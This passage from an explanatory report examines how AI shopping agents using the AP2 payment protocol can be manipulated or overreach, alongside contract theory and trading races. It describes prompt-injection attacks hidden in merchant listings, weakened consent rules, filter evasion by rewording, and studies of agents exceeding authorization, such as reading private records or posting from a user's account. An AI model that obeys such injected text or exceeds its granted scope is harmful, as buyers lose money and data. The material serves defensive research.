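Other findings fit the description of the class less well, so it is better understood as missing access checks of several kinds. For example, the merchant's server in the Python sample does not authenticate callers. It answered Louck's unauthenticated client, and he reads the code as allowing anyone who can reach the server to complete a checkout without going through the mandate checks.

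Louck built a proxy that sits between agents and commerce services. When an agent calls a sensitive tool, such as one that completes a checkout, the proxy requires a registered identity token and checks whether the caller may use that tool. Because the proxy makes this decision outside the language model, injected text cannot change it. The proxy blocked an unauthenticated checkout and a credential request from the wrong caller. In a separate test, it let through all 10,000 harmless requests.

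Louck reports in his summary that the proxy reduces the success of attacks in this class to zero, but this result applies only to flaws in traffic the proxy can see. According to his list of limitations, 8 of the 13 flaws, including the model substitution in CoralOS and the unenforced payee limits in AP2, are outside that traffic and must be fixed in the platforms themselves.

The payee limits matter most for the camera. An operator can check its system by submitting a test mandate with an unlisted payee and confirming that the credential provider refuses it.

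### How a $50 limit became an $80 authorization

Enforcing a mandate does not help if it contains the wrong limit. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this with a dishonest merchant and a buyer who wants one camera for no more than $50. Their shopping agent is a team of sub-agents. The consent sub-agent compares each proposed open mandate with the buyer's request. Under its original instructions, it must raise an alert whenever the proposed amount exceeds the buyer's limit or a restriction the buyer requested is missing.

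An update then changes only those instructions. The sub-agent may now accept a deviation if the rest of the transaction appears to justify it. The merchant can take advantage of this change without having caused it.

The merchant claims in its catalogue terms that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80 and that the payee will be determined at checkout. The merchant's quoting tool then returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The shopping agent copies the range into the open payment mandate, with a maximum of 8,000 cents, and the mandate has no list of allowed payees because the quote didn't name one. The consent sub-agent accepts the merchant's terms and quote as sufficient reason for the higher maximum and the missing payee list, and raises no alert.

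The trusted surface shows the buyer a camera expected to cost $50, and presents the $80 ceiling and the unrestricted payee as leeway for checkout. The buyer sees no warning, accepts the explanation, approves and goes offline. The merchant later signs a checkout for the same camera at $80, and the shopping agent signs the closed mandates. Every signature is genuine, and the price is within the mandate's limit.

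| Step | What it contributes | Check that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions for the consent sub-agent | Removes the alert that would have caught both changes | Accept instructions only from an approved release, and keep the alert rule in deterministic code |
| Merchant's catalogue terms | Supplies the justification that the weakened rule asks for | Keep merchant text labelled by origin, and never let it raise a ceiling or remove a restriction |
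| Quote with a price range and no payee | Puts the $80 maximum into the mandate and leaves the payee list out | Fix the format of the tool's answer, and have the trusted surface refuse a higher maximum or a missing payee list unless the buyer explicitly agreed to it |

According to Aviv and colleagues, the attack fails if any of these steps is missing. The check on the trusted surface is the most useful of the three defences because it only has to compare 8,000 with 5,000, and it works however the larger number got into the draft. But it works only if the trusted surface has the buyer's own figure. If the buyer types "$50" in a chat with the shopping agent, the trusted surface may receive only the agent's version. The buyer should therefore enter the cap on the trusted surface, in a field the agent cannot fill in.

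The missing payee list could cost more than the extra $30. In the demonstration, the merchant overcharges for a real camera. But with no restriction on payees, a thief who obtained the agent's key could try to send the full $80 to any payee until the mandate expired.

In this scenario, the trusted surface showed the buyer the higher figure and the buyer approved it, so the merchant could defend the charge with a genuine approval. Aviv and colleagues treat a screen that shows $50 while the buyer signs for $80 as a separate threat.

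The researchers wrote their testbed's consent rule as a prompt, which real deployments may not do. Automated scanning may miss the weaknesses that made the attack possible. Aviv and colleagues wrote a scanner that inspects an AP2 system's code and probes a test copy. In a multi-agent deployment, it missed both the manipulation of an agent's context before signing and the combination of individually valid actions by sub-agents.

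### Escalation without an outside attacker

Agents also exceed their scope when nobody is manipulating them. Zhang, Li and colleagues collected 44 documented cases and expanded them into 286 test tasks in ten areas, including online shopping. In one task, the user lets an agent consult a programming forum about an error, and the agent posts a reply from the user's account. The researchers deliberately left the forbidden action possible in every task, so the test measures whether agents stay within their authorization when nothing enforces it.

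In one study, agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. The rate was almost the same at the higher level of reasoning effort (19.1%) as at the lower (19.3%), and it was also 19.1% among runs in which the agent completed the task. These rates may be underestimates because the researchers counted only forbidden actions they had defined in advance.

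Across 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authorization in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% of runs with malicious injections. Injection is not necessarily the smaller danger, because merchants can keep rewording their attacks. But a defence against injection alone would not stop agents from exceeding their authorization under ordinary pressure.

Agents could ask a simulated user questions, and did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs. The rate of unauthorized actions was 14.0% in those runs and 21.6% in the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. But the agents chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused the lower rate. The camera buyer cannot answer while offline, so the agent should raise foreseeable questions before the buyer leaves.

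In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates of unauthorized action by building a tempting shortcut into each of 648 tasks. In their introductory example, an agent has all the contact details it needs to draft an email but also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox. Models that completed at least 90% of the tasks took unauthorized actions in 43% to 61% of runs. The three Llama models did so in less than 17% of runs but completed only 27% to 63% of the tasks, so their lower rates may partly reflect how little they did. The more capable models could usually have avoided unauthorized actions, since at least one recorded run finished the work without any on 86% of the tasks analysed.

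Cao and colleagues present these figures as a stress test, not as rates for ordinary use. Their automatic filter accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took an unauthorized shortcut. Half of the trial runs used a Qwen model that later had the highest rate of all, and the filter may have inflated that rate. In a human audit of 20 tasks, the permitted route was judged feasible in only 70%.

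In most cases of overreach, the agent collected unnecessary data early in a task. An agent shopping for a camera, for example, might read old orders and private messages to work out the buyer's taste. A spending cap doesn't prevent this, so the buyer's side also needs to limit which records the agent can open.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues suggest a simple explanation for unnecessary tool use. Let *θ* be the agent's estimate of the probability that a task requires a particular tool. Using an unnecessary tool has a cost *c*₁, and leaving out a necessary one has a cost *c*₂. The expected cost of using the tool is (1 − *θ*)*c*₁, and the expected cost of leaving it out is *θc*₂. Using it is therefore the cheaper choice whenever

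*θ* > *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

If failing to call a needed tool counts as nine times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. Many tools can pass that threshold when a request is vague, most of which a precise request would rule out.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues do not claim that models actually perform this calculation, but their experiments fit this account. They gave seven models requests in eight areas, including shopping, and compared the tools each model called with the smallest sufficient set. On average, the models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as necessary. Precise requests produced almost no excess, but vague ones led to 2.7 times the necessary number. Buyers can apply this finding by naming the product and the shop where possible.

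A grant can also become too wide because the buyer's wishes change. Donald Kossmann, technology chief of the payment-dispute firm Chargebacks911, points out in Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* that permissions may remain valid long afterwards. If an agent has a mandate to buy a camera by Friday and the buyer receives one as a gift on Tuesday, the agent may still buy another. Kossmann's firm has a commercial interest in such disputes, but the problem is real. Short expiry times and easy cancellation reduce it.

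Recent frontier models have also exceeded their authorized scope in tests outside marketplaces. OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked out-of-scope targets in simulated cyber tests, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

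### Spending policies

A spending policy can combine four kinds of control, which close different gaps between the three scopes.

| Control | What it does | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Limits the financial loss | The wrong product, the wrong payee, misuse of data | Blocks good purchases just above the cap |
| Typed constraints, meaning limits in fixed fields such as product number, payee and expiry | Narrow the grant towards the intention | Wishes that no field can express, such as "good in low light" | Somebody has to fill in the fields correctly in advance |
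| Policy check outside the model | Keeps the agent's actions within the grant | Mistakes in the policy, and actions through another channel | Engineering work, and a record of earlier actions |
| Human approval | Compares a proposed action with the intention | Misleading descriptions, and requests approved unread | The buyer has to be available |

A cap needs to specify whether it applies to each purchase or to the whole mandate. A cap of $50 per purchase permits the separate orders for a camera body and lens, but a cap of $50 on the whole mandate does not. The cap must also be converted correctly into a payment instruction. Mao and colleagues note that an agent can reason correctly and still produce a wrong transaction through an encoding or unit error. AP2 expresses amounts in whole cents, which makes a unit error a realistic risk.

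Typed constraints are more useful than instructions in ordinary language because a program can test them. For the camera, a policy check on the buyer's side would run before the agent's key signs anything and confirm that:

- the total, including delivery and any earlier payments under the mandate, is at most 5,000 cents
- the product and the payee are on the approved lists
- the agent has not already bought a camera
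- the mandate has neither expired nor been cancelled

Checking the total and the number of cameras requires a record of past purchases. A merchant sees only its own orders, and the credential provider may see the payments but not the goods. The buyer's side is therefore the best place to detect permitted purchases that combine into a forbidden one, if the agent cannot edit the record.

An agent could instead review its own plan. Zhang, Wan and colleagues had models justify each planned tool call based on the user's request, then removed the calls without a good justification. This reduced unnecessary access to private data by 43%, and most of the improvement came from removing calls rather than writing justifications. The method helps when nobody has written a list of permissions, but it depends on the model's judgement, so it should supplement an external check rather than replace it.

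Some effects arise from many agents acting together, and no single buyer's policy can prevent them. Mao and colleagues describe many agents, built on similar models, reacting the same way to one false signal. If thousands of agents buy cameras at once, they may push up the price even though each stays within its grant. Mao and colleagues recommend market-level controls, such as automatic trading halts.

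Human approval is the only one of the four controls that can directly check a purchase against what the buyer intended. It still failed in the $80 demonstration, because the buyer approved a misleading explanation after the automatic alert had disappeared. Approval works better after the policy check, when the screen can show the exact difference, such as "limit $50, requested $80". For a $50 purchase, the buyer should approve the open mandate once and be asked again only if the agent needs an exception.

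### What strict limits cost

Tight limits make agents less useful. A $50 cap blocks a suitable camera at $51, a list of approved products excludes a model released yesterday, and a single permitted shop may be out of stock. In each case, the agent must either abandon the purchase or return to the buyer, who delegated the task to avoid dealing with it. Mao and colleagues describe the same dilemma for designers, whose policies can be loose enough to permit large unauthorized payments or strict enough to obstruct legitimate ones.

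Defenders of strict limits can reply that agents often don't need broader permissions. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave models an exact list of permitted tools, the models made substantially fewer unnecessary calls, and task completion did not fall. However, the lists came from the researchers' answer key, whereas a camera buyer has to write the limits before anyone knows which offers exist. "Completion" also meant only that a model called the necessary tools.

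Whether to raise an agent's spending cap depends on how much more the buyer could lose. Suppose a $50 cap blocks one purchase in ten that the buyer would have welcomed at a slightly higher price, and each refusal costs the buyer $5 in inconvenience. The cap then costs an average of 50 cents per purchase. Raising it to $80 puts another $30 at risk, so the increase is worthwhile only if merchants exploit the full margin in fewer than one in 60 purchases. If a $55 cap would allow the same blocked purchases, raising the cap to that level is worthwhile as long as merchants exploit the full margin in fewer than one in ten. A buyer who wants some flexibility can therefore allow $5 for delivery, setting that margin before any merchant has influenced the mandate.

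## Ambiguity: valid signatures on purchases the buyer did not mean

Suppose the buyer asks for "a good camera for at most $50" and goes offline. The agent buys a $48 action camera from an approved shop. The buyer wanted to photograph a family party indoors, where this camera takes poor pictures. The agent stayed within its scope and the shop sent what it had sold. The instruction allowed several purchases, and the agent chose one the buyer did not mean.

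This can happen without anyone cheating, but a dishonest merchant can also cause it, for example with the kind of misleading listing described earlier.

### Drafting, display and performance

The buyer's meaning can get lost at three points: when the agent drafts limits from the buyer's words, when the trusted surface displays those limits for signature, and when someone judges whether the delivered goods meet them.

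The mandates have fields for the price limit and the list of cameras but none for "good", because the two limits that AP2 defines for an open checkout mandate cover only merchants and items. Developers may define further limits, such as a minimum customer rating, if they specify a name, a data format and a test for each. But a verifier must treat any limit it does not recognise as failed, so the agent could buy only from merchants that had adopted the new limit. The merchant would also run the test itself, possibly on ratings it controls.

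The display may show the buyer something different from what the key signs. Aviv and colleagues list several versions of this threat. The screen may show a summary that differs from the signed fields, or somebody may alter the cart between the buyer's review and the signing. AP2 also lets an agent reveal only parts of a mandate, so the trusted surface may receive one value while the verifier later receives a different signed one.

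A sample request in AP2's documentation shows how the purchase a buyer sees could differ from the one the buyer signs. The agent sends the trusted surface one object with the text for the confirmation screen and another with the mandates to sign. The prices in the sample match, at 150 dollars in the screen text and 15,000 cents in the mandate, but the agent supplied both. If the trusted surface did not compare them, a manipulated agent could show the buyer one purchase and get a signature on another. The trusted surface should therefore generate the confirmation screen from the mandates.

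Product names need a separate check. Each acceptable item in a mandate has an identifier and a title, but the merchant's test compares only identifiers. An agent could pair the title of a compact camera with the catalogue number of a toy. The buyer would read the title and sign what was on the screen, and the toy would still pass the merchant's test. To prevent this, the trusted surface can look up each identifier in a catalogue that the agent cannot edit and display the name listed there.

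The agreed terms may also not be enough to determine whether the delivered camera is acceptable. In AP2's sample, the merchant's signed checkout contains a product number, title, price, quantity, and shipping and return policies, so a camera with a scratched lens would still match it.

### Why no instruction can cover everything

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what should happen in every situation that may arise. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, and so is any instruction to an agent. The camera buyer may not think of refurbished models, or of cameras that need a monthly subscription. Even when buyers can foresee a situation, covering it takes effort. Let *p* be the chance that the situation arises, *L* the loss if the instruction does not cover it, and *c* the cost of writing and reading the extra term. The term is worth adding only if

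*pL* > *c*

If a subscription camera would cost the buyer $40 and the chance of getting one is 1 in 200, a term excluding it is worth 20 cents. A buyer who values the half minute it takes to add the term at 25 cents should leave it out. Someone buying one $50 camera can't spread the cost of a careful contract over thousands of orders, as a large company can.

More detail can also make the display problem worse. A mandate with 30 limits expresses the buyer's wishes more fully than one with four, but the buyer is less likely to read all 30 before signing. Some terms remain useless however carefully the buyer writes them, because no outsider can verify them. The buyer can see that the party photographs look dull, but a payment company cannot test whether they are "good".

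Since gaps will remain, it matters who decides what the contract leaves open. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, 1986) made this question central to the theory and called the power to decide "residual control". In an unattended AP2 purchase, the shopping agent has most of that power because it chooses among the purchases that the limits permit. A merchant may refuse a purchase or ask for the buyer to return, but only the agent compares offers, so its judgement is the natural target for a merchant who wants to sell a worse camera.

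### What a valid signature proves

AP2 promises that its records give "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent". The argument behind that promise can be set out for the camera as follows:

1. The signature on the open mandate is valid.
2. The key signs only when the buyer approves on the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows the buyer the content that the key signs.
4. A buyer who approves content after seeing it authorizes every purchase that fits it.
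5. The purchase of the action camera fits it.
6. Therefore, the buyer authorized the purchase of the action camera.

Cryptography supports the first premise, and the merchant and the credential provider check the fifth. The second depends on who holds the key. Under one of AP2's two trust models, the company that provides the agent signs the mandate with its own key, and merchants rely on the company's assurance that the buyer consented. The third premise fails if what the buyer saw on the screen differs from the mandate.

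Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion depends on what "authorized" means. If it means that the buyer accepts responsibility for the purchase, the argument works. If it means that the buyer wanted this kind of purchase, the argument also needs the premise that the signed content came from the buyer's own intention. A buyer can approve a draft that someone else has shaped. In the previous section's demonstration, the merchant's terms raised a $50 limit to $80 before the buyer signed.

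The AP2 specification does not cover how the agent works out what the buyer wants, yet it claims that the limits let a verifier confirm that a purchase matches the buyer's intent. A verifier can only compare the purchase with the draft that the buyer signed.

AP2 version 0.1 came closer to recording the buyer's intention. Its Intent Mandate could include a "prompt playback", in which the agent stated its understanding of the request in ordinary language for the buyer to sign. A sentence such as "a camera for indoor portraits" is easier to check than a list of catalogue numbers. The mandate schema in version 0.2 has no such field, although the agent must still repeat its understanding to the buyer. However, if a merchant has already influenced the agent, the playback may reflect that influence. It would be better to store the buyer's original words and hide them from merchants unless a dispute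 arises.

### Whether buyers should be bound by what their agents draft

A defender of AP2 can reply that commerce has never required proof of what people meant. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, which said the seller was not responsible for defects. The machine broke down, and an English court held her to the form. Consumer laws in many countries have softened such results, but the rule has good reasons behind it. Sellers cannot know what a buyer meant, and few would ship goods if buyers could cancel by claiming to have meant something else.

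The reply might seem even stronger when an agent drafts the terms, because the camera buyer signs terms their own agent wrote, while the café owner signed the seller's form. People who use an assistant normally bear the risk of its mistakes, and the buyer is better placed than the shop to choose a reliable assistant.

A table of likely disputes in version 0.1 of AP2 is consistent with this. The table is only a guide, since each payment network sets its own liability rules. If the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the buyer approves the final cart, the key evidence is the signed cart containing the blue shoes. If the buyer was absent, the adjudicator compares the purchase with the Intent Mandate. For a request such as "a good camera", this comparison would show no violation unless the buyer's purpose was on record.

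But the court in *L'Estrange* limited its rule about signatures to cases without fraud or misrepresentation. In *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning* (1951), a shop assistant told a customer that a form excluded liability only for damage to the beads and sequins on her dress, but it excluded liability for all damage. The cleaners stained the dress and could not rely on the form. A merchant whose false listing leads an agent to draft worse terms is in much the same position as the cleaners, even if the buyer never read the listing.

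The signature should therefore protect an honest merchant who relied on it, but not one whose false statements caused the mismatch. Applying this distinction requires a record of what the agent read. AP2's mandates and receipts preserve the final checkout but not the product description that influenced the choice, so the buyer's side should keep a copy of each listing the agent used. This distinction does not help the buyer when a persuasive statement is true. A merchant may truthfully claim that its $48 camera beats a $35 one on every listed specification, and an agent may give that claim too much weight. The merchant has not misrepresented anything, so the buyer would need a better agent or narrower limits.

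### A first test of manipulated choices

Experiments can measure how easily merchants influence an agent before anything is signed. Aviv and colleagues rated this kind of manipulation at 7.2 out of 10, just inside their high-risk band, which none of the display threats reached.

*Whispers of Wealth*, published in January 2026, tested a shopping agent built on AP2 version 0.1 and driven by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every trial the user asked for basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten trials with ordinary listings, no irrelevant product came first. The researchers then hid an instruction in one product's description, telling the agent to rank that product first. It came first in all ten trials with the instruction. In six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's stated wishes. In the other four the product partly suited the request, so the instruction's effect is harder to separate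 from ordinary relevance.

In the study's other attack, a dishonest user tries to persuade the agent to reveal another user's stored details. The agent exposed them in two of ten trials and attempted part of the access in three more.

With ten trials per condition, these percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals are about 72% to 100% for the ranking attack and about 6% to 51% for the data leak. The researchers used one model and one shopping request, wrote the attacks by hand and tested no defence. They also measured which product the agent ranked first, so a user who was present could still have rejected it. The study shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is across models and products.

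### Larger tests on version 0.2

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes a much larger study, run in September 2026 on AP2's unmodified sample code, version 0.2.0. The study used the sample agent for buyers who are present, and that agent puts no limits in its mandates. In the attacks, the user is honest and a merchant controls the product text.

| Attack | Effect of the merchant's text | Model | Success rate (95% interval) |
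|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | The agent looks up another user's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 trials (79–96%) |
| Branded Whisper | The signed cart has an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 trials (42–69%) |
| Selection Whisper | The agent recommends a more expensive product from the listing | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73% of 90 trials (63–81%) |

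Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper give the agent an instruction, which developers can train a model to distrust. Selection Whisper gives the agent only a supposed fact, for example that the cheaper camera has been discontinued and the more expensive one replaces it. The agent draws its own conclusion, and the resulting cart contains a genuine product at its listed price.

The three rates are not directly comparable. Selection Whisper succeeded in only 23% of trials against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the older model. Louck and colleagues also improved the wording of the other two attacks over three rounds. On the same model, Vault Whisper's success rate rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%, and Branded Whisper's rose from 14% to 34% and then 56%. The table therefore shows the success rates for a merchant who has had time to experiment.

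Choosing a more capable model did not reliably help. Selection Whisper succeeded in 23% to 73% of trials across 17 Google models. Gemini 2.5 Pro first appeared to resist completely, but a length limit had cut off its answers before it named a product. When the researchers raised the limit and counted only finished answers, the success rate was 62%. GPT-5.5 followed the claim in 41% of trials and Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. Claude Opus 5 otherwise declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand, asked the merchant about availability or proposed another product.

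An agent does better to check a real merchant's stock claim than to ignore it, because the claim may be true and an agent that ignored every stock notice would waste time on cameras nobody can supply. Louck and colleagues found one model that usually checked, which suggests that developers can train this behaviour, but a marketplace cannot require every buyer to use that model.

The effect also appeared outside AP2. The added sentence changed the agent's choice in 30 of 30 trials on an unmodified installation of uAgents and in 29 of 30 on CoralOS. No such changes occurred in 30 control trials on each. The next section covers further manipulation results from Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market.

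Louck and colleagues then tried the attack on Google's consumer assistant. The assistant rejected the merchant's sentence in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all 12 when the sentence was on a web page the assistant fetched. Three other wordings succeeded in 7, 11 and 12 of 12 trials, and a page without the added sentence never changed the recommendation. The product apparently filtered what users typed but not the pages it retrieved, where merchants' text normally appears. With so few trials, the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

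### Binding the cart to the listing

The same paper proposes a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). It checks whether the resulting transaction agrees with other records, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. It has a separate control for each attack.

To defend against Vault Whisper, the agent sends the current session's identifier instead of an email address when it asks for payment methods. The credential provider uses the identifier to work out which user is logged in, then returns a single-use token that works only for that session, cart and merchant. A simpler check that each session can access only its own account would also stop the leak, but the token adds protection against a merchant reusing it for another cart.

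The shopping agent defends against Branded Whisper by saving a copy of the listing when it displays the products. A-VIP accepts the cart only if every line matches a listed product and price, the quantity and currency are right, and the total equals the sum of the lines. The payee must be the merchant that displayed the product. These checks rejected all seven kinds of altered cart that Louck and colleagues tested and produced no false alarms.

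The limits in AP2's mandates would block some altered carts. Louck and colleagues applied some of these limits to the results of attacks on 27 models. A list of allowed payees rejected all 634 redirected payments, and a price ceiling set at the requested amount rejected all 534 inflated prices. But the ceiling accepted all 597 carts with an unrequested extra item, because the total had not changed. They did not test AP2's limit on items, which should catch these cases, since it rejects a checkout with more items than the mandate specifies. Comparing the charge with the listing is still useful for the camera buyer, because if a merchant lists a camera for $35 and then charges $45, the charge is within the $50 cap and only the saved listing reveals the change.

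Selection Whisper passes all these checks, and A-VIP's comparisons rejected none of 68 successful attacks. As a fallback, A-VIP asks the buyer to confirm whenever the agent chooses a product that costs more than the cheapest one matching the request. This rule flagged all 68, but it was bound to, because in every attack the merchant was promoting a more expensive product.

The rule also interrupts legitimate purchases. Of 24 honest requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, 16 stated no budget, and A-VIP asked for confirmation in all of them. The other eight stated a budget and went through without confirmation, because A-VIP treats a budget as permission to spend up to it. Louck and colleagues conclude that a budget removes the interruptions without weakening the protection, which is hard to reconcile with the rule they describe. If the camera buyer sets a cap of $50,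 a false claim could still move the agent from a $35 camera to a $49 one. The cap limits the buyer's loss, here $14, but A-VIP gives no warning because the purchase is within budget.

A-VIP misses some other cases:

- The merchant promotes a poor camera at the lowest price, so the buyer loses quality rather than money.
- The merchant sells an unwanted accessory and the camera under one product number.
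- The shopping agent itself is dishonest and saves a false copy of the listing. Louck and colleagues assume an honest agent, but AP2 does not.
- The buyer approves the confirmation without reading it.

The word "good" also weakens the spending rule, because somebody has to decide which cameras match the request before identifying the cheapest. If a language model makes that decision after reading the listings, a merchant can try to influence it. AP2's sample agent for absent buyers is the closest to the camera case, but Louck and colleagues have not yet run a live test of Selection Whisper on it.

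### Asking the buyer first

The simplest response to an unclear instruction is to ask what it means. Asking "What will you photograph?" would have kept the agent from buying the action camera. A question is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents exceeds the trouble of answering it. If the agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong and returning a camera costs $8, a question that removes the doubt is worth up to $2.40. Later questions are usually worth less, and a buyer who has to answer ten might as well choose the camera without an agent.

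If the agent asks only after the buyer has left, the purchase must wait, and the price may change in the meantime. Version 0.1 of AP2 gives the example of an agent with $1,000 to buy two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible. The merchant finds three suitable options, so it may call the buyer back to choose among them. This works if the merchant is honest, but a dishonest one could leave out its best offer. The buyer's agent should therefore compile the options from several sellers.

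Attackers can also exploit questions. Aviv and colleagues include the threat of a tool server displaying a prompt that resembles an AP2 consent screen but leaves no record on the trusted surface. The trusted surface should therefore ask any question whose answer would change the mandate.

### Criteria that a program can test

Acceptance criteria state in advance what the seller must deliver, in a form that a program can test. For the camera, they might require a particular model number, delivery by Friday, at least 12 megapixels and free returns for 30 days. Clear criteria help anyone who later judges the purchase, including an escrow evaluator.

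Measurable criteria take work to write, and they give sellers a reason to meet them as cheaply as possible. For example, a camera can meet a 12-megapixel requirement and still have a terrible lens. A program can run and test a digital service after delivery, but a person or a laboratory has to check a camera.

A right of return is often the better criterion for goods, because the buyer can try the camera before judging whether it is "good". The seller bears the risk that buyers will use the camera for a weekend and send it back, and will probably raise the price to cover it. AP2 version 0.1 mentioned refundability as something an Intent Mandate could specify, but the standard limits in version 0.2 do not include it.

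### Keeping merchant text out of the decision

Defences against prompt injection often try to separate a merchant's text from the buyer's instructions. Some mark the boundary between the two, and others train the model to disregard commands found in retrieved text. These methods address Branded Whisper, but Selection Whisper contains no command for the model to disregard.

Filters have a similar weakness. A-VIP includes a text scanner as a secondary defence, and Louck and colleagues had language models keep rewriting the attacks to get past it. This worked in 79% of Branded Whisper cases and 17% of Vault Whisper cases. The scanner also flagged 12% of harmless examples in a test with varied text.

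Stronger separation can make an agent less useful, slower or more expensive to run. Louck and colleagues report that CaMeL, which keeps the part of an agent that plans actions away from untrusted text, reduces the share of useful work by several percentage points. MELON runs the model again and compares the results, which adds seconds to each request. Task Shield uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's task, which costs about a dollar per thousand requests. That tenth of a cent is trivial for the purchase of a single camera, but it matters more to a payment company that handles millions of requests. The judging model may also be misled if it reads the false claim.

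For the step that chooses a product, a marketplace can also let merchants supply only fixed fields, such as price, stock and product number. This removes persuasive prose, but also useful warnings, such as a note that a camera has no flash. Merchants can still enter false values, so the buyer's side has to verify any that affect the choice.

### Default rules

A default rule settles what the instruction leaves open. In the concert example, AP2 version 0.1 allows the merchant to supply the cheapest tickets that meet the criteria instead of calling the user back. A default requires no attention from the buyer at the time, but it will be wrong for some buyers. A rule that picks the cheapest camera gives sellers a reason to offer the worst product that qualifies.

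Some defaults encourage the better-informed party to reveal what it knows. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called these penalty defaults in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). If purchases were returnable at the seller's expense whenever the checkout omitted a return policy, sellers with stricter terms would have to state them before the agent chose. But small sellers that forgot to fill in the return policy field would also have to pay for returns.

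For an unattended purchase, a default rule can replace the agent's judgement at the moment of choice. Before leaving, the buyer approves a short list of suitable cameras and at least two shops. Deterministic code then buys the cheapest available camera on the list, including delivery. A merchant's claim that a newer model is better has no effect on that code. If a merchant claims that the cheapest camera is out of stock, the code requests a signed checkout for it anyway and tries the other shop if the merchant refuses. A merchant who lies about stock therefore risks losing the sale to a competitor. The buyer misses any unlisted bargain that appears later, and still has to check the list carefully, because merchants' descriptions may have influenced the agent when it drew up the list.

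## Timing: speed advantages, races and reused authorizations

A fixed list of approved cameras limits what the agent may buy, but an attacker can still exploit the order in which messages arrive. A trader may buy at a seller's old price before the seller corrects it. Two requests may reach a payment server so close together that both spend the same $50. Someone may reuse a genuine authorization after the purchase it was meant for. Buying at an old price can happen even when every program works as designed, so preventing it requires changing the market's rules. Spending money twice or reusing an authorization is possible only if a verifier keeps poor records, which better code can prevent.

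### Trading against an outdated quote

Latency arbitrage is profiting by reacting to information sooner than others, usually by trading against an outdated price. Suppose a seller's agent offers cameras at $45 and checks its supplier's prices every five seconds. The supplier announces a shortage, and the same camera now sells for $60 elsewhere. A trader's agent reads the announcement within a tenth of a second, buys 20 cameras at $45 before the seller's agent updates its price, and resells them for a gain of $300, not counting costs.

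The seller bears the loss at first but will probably raise prices to recover it. If one sale in 50 goes to such a trader and costs the seller $15, the other 49 buyers would each have to pay about 31 cents more to cover the loss.

Sellers can limit how many cameras they sell at one quoted price and give each quote a short expiry time. In AP2, a seller can also recheck the supplier's price just before signing the checkout, because that signature fixes the price. But a dishonest seller can exploit this check by completing orders when its costs have fallen and withdrawing when they have risen. The marketplace should record withdrawn quotes and penalise sellers who withdraw only when it suits them.

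### Why faster sellers do not end the race

Stock exchanges have a much faster version of this problem. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace it to exchanges trading continuously and handling requests one at a time. Suppose five equally fast firms learn at the same moment that a share is worth more. One has an offer to sell at the old price and tries to cancel it, while the other four try to buy. The exchange acts on whichever message arrives first, so the firm with the offer cancels in time only one time in five. With *N* equally fast firms, it fails with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*. Being as fast as its rivals does not protect it, so it has to charge all its customers more to cover the losses.

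The argument holds even though all five firms know the same thing. It also explains why firms keep spending on speed, since each investment shortens the race without removing the opportunity that started it. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) gives the example of a privately built $300 million project in 2010.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). Ordinary market data show only successful orders, so the researchers used London Stock Exchange message records, which include failed attempts, to identify the losers as well as the winners. They found about one race per minute for each share in the FTSE 100 index. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

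An average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). Across all trading, the races cost roughly half a cent per $100 traded. The researchers estimate that eliminating them would make it 17% cheaper to trade with firms that post prices, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

A rate of half a cent per $100 would add about a fifth of a cent to the price a buyer pays for a $45 camera. The figure for an agent marketplace could be lower, because camera prices change less often than share prices. It could also be higher, because a seller's agent that checks its costs every five seconds leaves an outdated offer open far longer than a trading firm on a stock exchange does.

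### How batch auctions reduce the value of speed

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects sealed orders for a short, fixed interval and then matches them all at a single price.

Suppose a trader reacts 10 milliseconds sooner than a seller, and the interval lasts one second. After most news, the trader's order and the seller's correction both arrive before the auction closes, so the lead is worthless. It helps only when news arrives in a 10-millisecond window near the end, which is too late for the seller but not for the trader. If *δ* is the lead and *τ* is the interval, speed matters for this share of news arrivals:

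*δ*/*τ* = 10/1,000 = 1%

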